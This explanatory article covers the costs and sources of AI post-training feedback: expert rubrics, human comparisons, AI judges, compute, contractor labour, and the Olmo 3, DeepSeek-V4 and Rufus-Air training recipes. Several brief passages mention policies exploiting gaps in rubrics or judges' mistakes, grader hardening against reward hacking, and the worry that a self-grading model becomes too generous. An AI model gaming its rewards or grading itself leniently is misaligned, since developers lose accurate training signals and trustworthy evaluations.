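At this scale, expert rubrics cost about five times as much as ordinary human comparisons. Excluding audit costs, the rubrics become cheaper only above about 122 responses per prompt. If the comparisons also need a lawyer, at $25 a pair, the break-even point falls to about 24 responses per prompt.

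A developer can get more than 122 responses from each task by sampling more per prompt or by using the same tasks in several training runs. With 64 responses per prompt in each of five runs, the rubric's cost falls to 94 cents per response. *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026) reports using the same 865 tasks for two successive rounds of reinforcement learning. In an extreme case, the mathematics experiment with a single training problem, one answer key was used to score more than a million responses. But a task stops being useful once the model has mastered it. One of Barber and Denain's sources suggested replacing tasks when the pass rate reaches about 70%.

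During RLHF, a reward model trained on human comparisons scores the responses, even on prompts that no rater saw, so developers don't pay people to compare every response. The cost of comparisons is therefore also spread over many responses, and it covers a wider range of prompts than the cost of a rubric, because a rubric for one supply agreement is of little use for another. But when the policy changes, the reward model can go out of date and the developer then has to buy more comparisons, while a good rubric still describes a good mark-up.

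The cheapest option in the table is from *MatrixReward*, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the rubrics. Some evidence suggests that model-written rubrics can be good enough. *Writer-R1* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that learned to write rubrics from 19,000 examples produced by a larger model. Three DeepSeek models revised their writing using its criteria, and the results scored as well as or slightly better than revisions based on human-curated criteria. That experiment used the rubrics to guide revision and not as rewards, so it did not test whether a policy trained on them would exploit their gaps.

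### The cost of computing

Running an AI judge is usually a small part of the computing cost. To train the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, developers used 20 machines to generate responses and 8 to update the model. The responses averaged more than 10,000 tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The judge was about the same size as the model being trained but could write at most 2,048 tokens, so judging a response probably took much less computing than generating it. A rubric judge that rereads a long response for each criterion could take a larger share.

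Running programs also costs money. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a cluster that manages hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once, each a closed-off space where a model can run code or use other software.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that developers can use a cheaper verifier because training tolerates errors in the rewards. It also says that rubric methods depend strongly on the verifier's quality. Mahmoud and colleagues got clearly worse results with a weaker judge. Judging is such a small share of the total cost that a better judge seems worth the money in most rubric training.

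High computing costs can also make expensive tasks worth buying. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that spending much less than $500 on a task would be inefficient for labs, and that this figure would soon rise to a few thousand dollars. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is easy to check. Barber and Denain cite Mechanize's estimate that labs spend about $2,400 on computing for each task. Suppose half of all $200 tasks are faulty and useless, compared with a tenth of $2,000 tasks. Counting the computing spent on faulty tasks, each usable task would cost about $5,200 at the lower price and $4,900 at the higher one.

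| Computing per task | Cost per usable task, at $200 each | Cost per usable task, at $2,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| $2,400 | $5,200 | $4,889 |
| $100 | $600 | $2,333 |

The expensive tasks are better value only when computing costs are high, and estimates of those costs are very uncertain. One estimate on Redwood Research's blog puts the computing cost of a hard software task at $10 to $1,000, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at 10 cents to $1 each. A reader replied that this was too low by a factor of ten or a hundred.

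### From crowd raters to professionals

OpenAI used about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, and much of their work was ranking responses. According to 凤凰网, people in the industry began to worry that models trained on ratings sounded clever but were not reliable enough to be useful. Programming was the exception, because a model could try something, run the code and find out whether it worked. AI companies have since paid billions of dollars for professionals to write criteria that could be used to check a model's work in other fields, a job closer to writing an exam and its marking scheme than to ranking responses.

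Mercor began in 2023 as a recruitment platform that used AI interviews to match overseas engineers with technology companies. It changed its business because so many AI developers asked it for professionals to produce training data. 凤凰网 says both OpenAI and Anthropic have been customers. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as other platforms that supply this labour. Traditional data vendors now also sell environments, competing with more than 35 specialist companies and the labs' own teams. Some of the work is ordinary software development. For example, environment companies hire overseas developers to copy food delivery sites.

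Pay varies widely. Mercor's postings ranged from $10 an hour for bilingual workers to $150 for finance experts, according to Fortune (2026). A listing described in InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) offered financial advisers $90 to $150 an hour to examine how a model builds portfolios, assesses risk and plans retirement withdrawals. Poets can earn $150 an hour, according to the page for Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, an interview with Mercor's chief executive.

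These rates don't necessarily provide a good income. Mercor claims to pay an average of $86 an hour and about $2 million a day, and says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. If these figures are correct, the average worker earns about $470 a week for five to six hours of work. That may suit people who want a small second job, but not those who need full-time work.

The worker whom 凤凰网 calls Katya was in the second group. She had lost work in content marketing to AI when she saw an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more. After an interview with an AI system, she had to agree to a background check and install monitoring software. Nobody told her whose model she was training. She liked the work and the pay, but the project stopped two days after she started, and a manager later announced that it was over. The next offer came on a Sunday evening. She accepted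 it, had an introductory meeting 45 minutes after signing the contract, and worked until she had to sleep.

This is one person's story, but other reporting describes similar conditions. According to Longreads' summary of a feature in The Verge, Josh Dzieza interviewed dozens of workers, including a screenwriter who called the work "the gig economy to the very extreme". The article on 凤凰网 appears to be a Chinese version of that feature, so the two aren't independent. Bianet describes platforms treating laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates as expendable despite their qualifications.

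Such conditions probably affect the data as well as the workers. Someone who is exhausted and doesn't know what the client wants is poorly placed to write a careful rubric. A researcher told Barber and Denain that it was hard to motivate contractors and to make sure they weren't just using language models. A founder said that managing experts and checking their work was difficult, but finding them wasn't especially hard.

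People also still judge model outputs. In Katya's second project, workers rated real conversations between users and a chatbot on qualities such as tone and whether the chatbot had followed instructions. Fortune describes contractors who use detailed rubrics to grade a model's financial memos and legal briefs. A developer that buys rubrics may therefore have people, rather than an AI judge, apply them.

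### What three recipes contain

Ettinger and colleagues published the data from every stage of Olmo 3, so their recipe is unusually easy to follow. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, they began with about 2.27 million demonstrations. The prompts came from public collections, including real conversations with chatbots. Other models, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, generated the responses. Automatic checks removed many bad examples. For one large set of programming problems, the team kept only responses that passed tests generated by GPT-4.1.

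The second stage used 200,000 preference comparisons that no rater had judged. For each prompt, the researchers labelled Qwen3 32B's response as chosen and the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B's as rejected. Further supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses lowered the model's average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, presumably because the model had already learned from better responses. Using DPO on the pairs instead raised the score to 72.9. Responses that are no longer worth imitating can therefore still be useful when a model is trained on how they differ from worse ones.

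In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the team used 104,869 prompts. Programs scored the responses to about 80% of them by comparing mathematical answers, running code or checking constraints such as a required format. An AI judge scored the rest, which were general chat, from 0 to 1, with a reference answer for some of them. It had no rubric for each prompt, so people defined success in much less detail here than in Foody's contract example.

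The researchers also tested which stages mattered, with one training run for each combination:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT and reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

The differences are small, but they suggest that the three kinds of data complement each other. The team also extended reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300, and the larger model was still improving at the end.

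DeepSeek-V4 comes closer to the shift that Foody describes. DeepSeek first trained specialist models for different fields, each with fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. Rules and test cases provided the rewards where answers were easy to check. For other tasks, the company says it stopped using reward models that give a single score and require extensive human annotation. Instead, it wrote or collected tasks with rubrics, and a model used the rubrics to judge the responses.

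DeepSeek used the policy itself as the judge, training the same network to answer and to evaluate, and says that this needed "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". It then combined the specialists in one model through on-policy distillation, which replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage it had used for DeepSeek-V3.2. Its description of the method doesn't include the number of annotations or rubrics, or who wrote the rubrics. The description also includes no direct test of whether a model that grades its own work becomes too generous, a reasonable worry given the evidence on self-preference.

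Rufus-Air, from September 2026, has a stage called RLHF, but its developers collected no new human labels for it. An open reward model scored the policy's responses during reinforcement learning (*Rufus-Air*, 2026). The team took prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset but did not train on the human choices that came with them. It left out prompts with complicated instructions and agent tasks because the reward model's scores didn't reliably reflect whether a response met all the requirements. Learned preferences and explicit checks may therefore suit different parts of the same training recipe.

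By contrast, Meta paid people for both the demonstrations and the comparisons used to train Llama 2 in 2023. But Meta had far more money than the Olmo team. The change is partly due to open models becoming good at providing responses and judgements, which lets smaller developers do without human data they could never have afforded.

### What the leading companies disclose

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have published less about how they train their main models. Anthropic doesn't say how many responses and rankings Claude produces from its constitution, and OpenAI has named several of its reward signals but hasn't published how it weights them. The PaLM 2 experiment by Google's researchers doesn't show how Google trains Gemini.

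According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. That would be modest next to computing budgets, such as the roughly $19 billion they cite as a projection for OpenAI's research and development computing in 2026.

An employee at an environment startup said that requests for reinforcement learning outnumbered requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. Labs can also use an environment to produce demonstrations by rejection sampling. One founder said that labs behind the frontier tended to prefer this because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up. Sellers don't always know which use a customer has in mind, so spending on environments is only a rough measure of spending on automatic feedback.

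### Why developers are changing the mix

Developers seem to be saving money on routine judgements while spending more on tasks and criteria that are hard to produce. Price is a good explanation for why they replace crowd raters with AI raters, but they also hire lawyers and financial advisers to write rubrics, and each rubric costs many times more than an ordinary comparison.

Speed matters more once training has begun. A step of reinforcement learning for Olmo 3 took about 17 minutes, most of it spent generating responses. Human raters would struggle to score each new batch in that time, and Meta's comparisons for Llama 2 arrived weekly. An automatic grader can score the policy's current responses quickly enough, which avoids out-of-date data. A reward model is just as fast, so speed isn't a reason to prefer rubrics or unit tests. Their advantage is that their standard doesn't depend on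 which responses people happened to compare. Preparing them can be slow, and one founder told Barber and Denain that it takes "many many iterations" to protect a grader against reward hacking.

Consistency is a weaker reason, since a policy can learn to exploit the consistent mistakes of a program or an AI judge.

Vendors and investors often say that expertise is scarce. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, an interview with two people from the environment company Prime Intellect, presents reinforcement learning as a way to "trade compute for expertise". A lawyer's rubric can guide thousands of attempts, whereas a demonstration shows only one good answer. That argument makes sense, but the founder who had little trouble finding experts suggests that people who can manage them and check the results are scarcer.

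The most persuasive reason may be that automatic checks worked so well in programming and mathematics. A developer whose model improved through trial and error on code has good reason to try the same approach on contracts. This would also explain why labs will pay more for a task than they used to pay for a comparison.

It is harder to establish whether developers get more for their money. In 100 hours, a lawyer could write about 33 demonstrations or 33 rubrics at three hours each, or make 400 comparisons at 15 minutes each. A fair test would train copies of the same model on each set and have other lawyers judge the results. Existing studies hold other things equal. Gunjal and colleagues used the same prompts with different rewards, and Hou and colleagues matched the number of responses, but neither matched the cost of the human work. Lambert says that no study has determined the best balance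 between human and AI preference data across all domains, partly because academics can rarely obtain enough high-quality human data.

Lambert also reports that leading labs still treat their human preference data as a major competitive advantage. This is important evidence that automatic feedback hasn't made human preferences obsolete, since labs would have little reason to guard data that a cheap AI rater could reproduce. However, he suggests that some of the advantage may come from the prompts real users write and the feedback they give through ordinary use, which competitors can't simply buy from a vendor.
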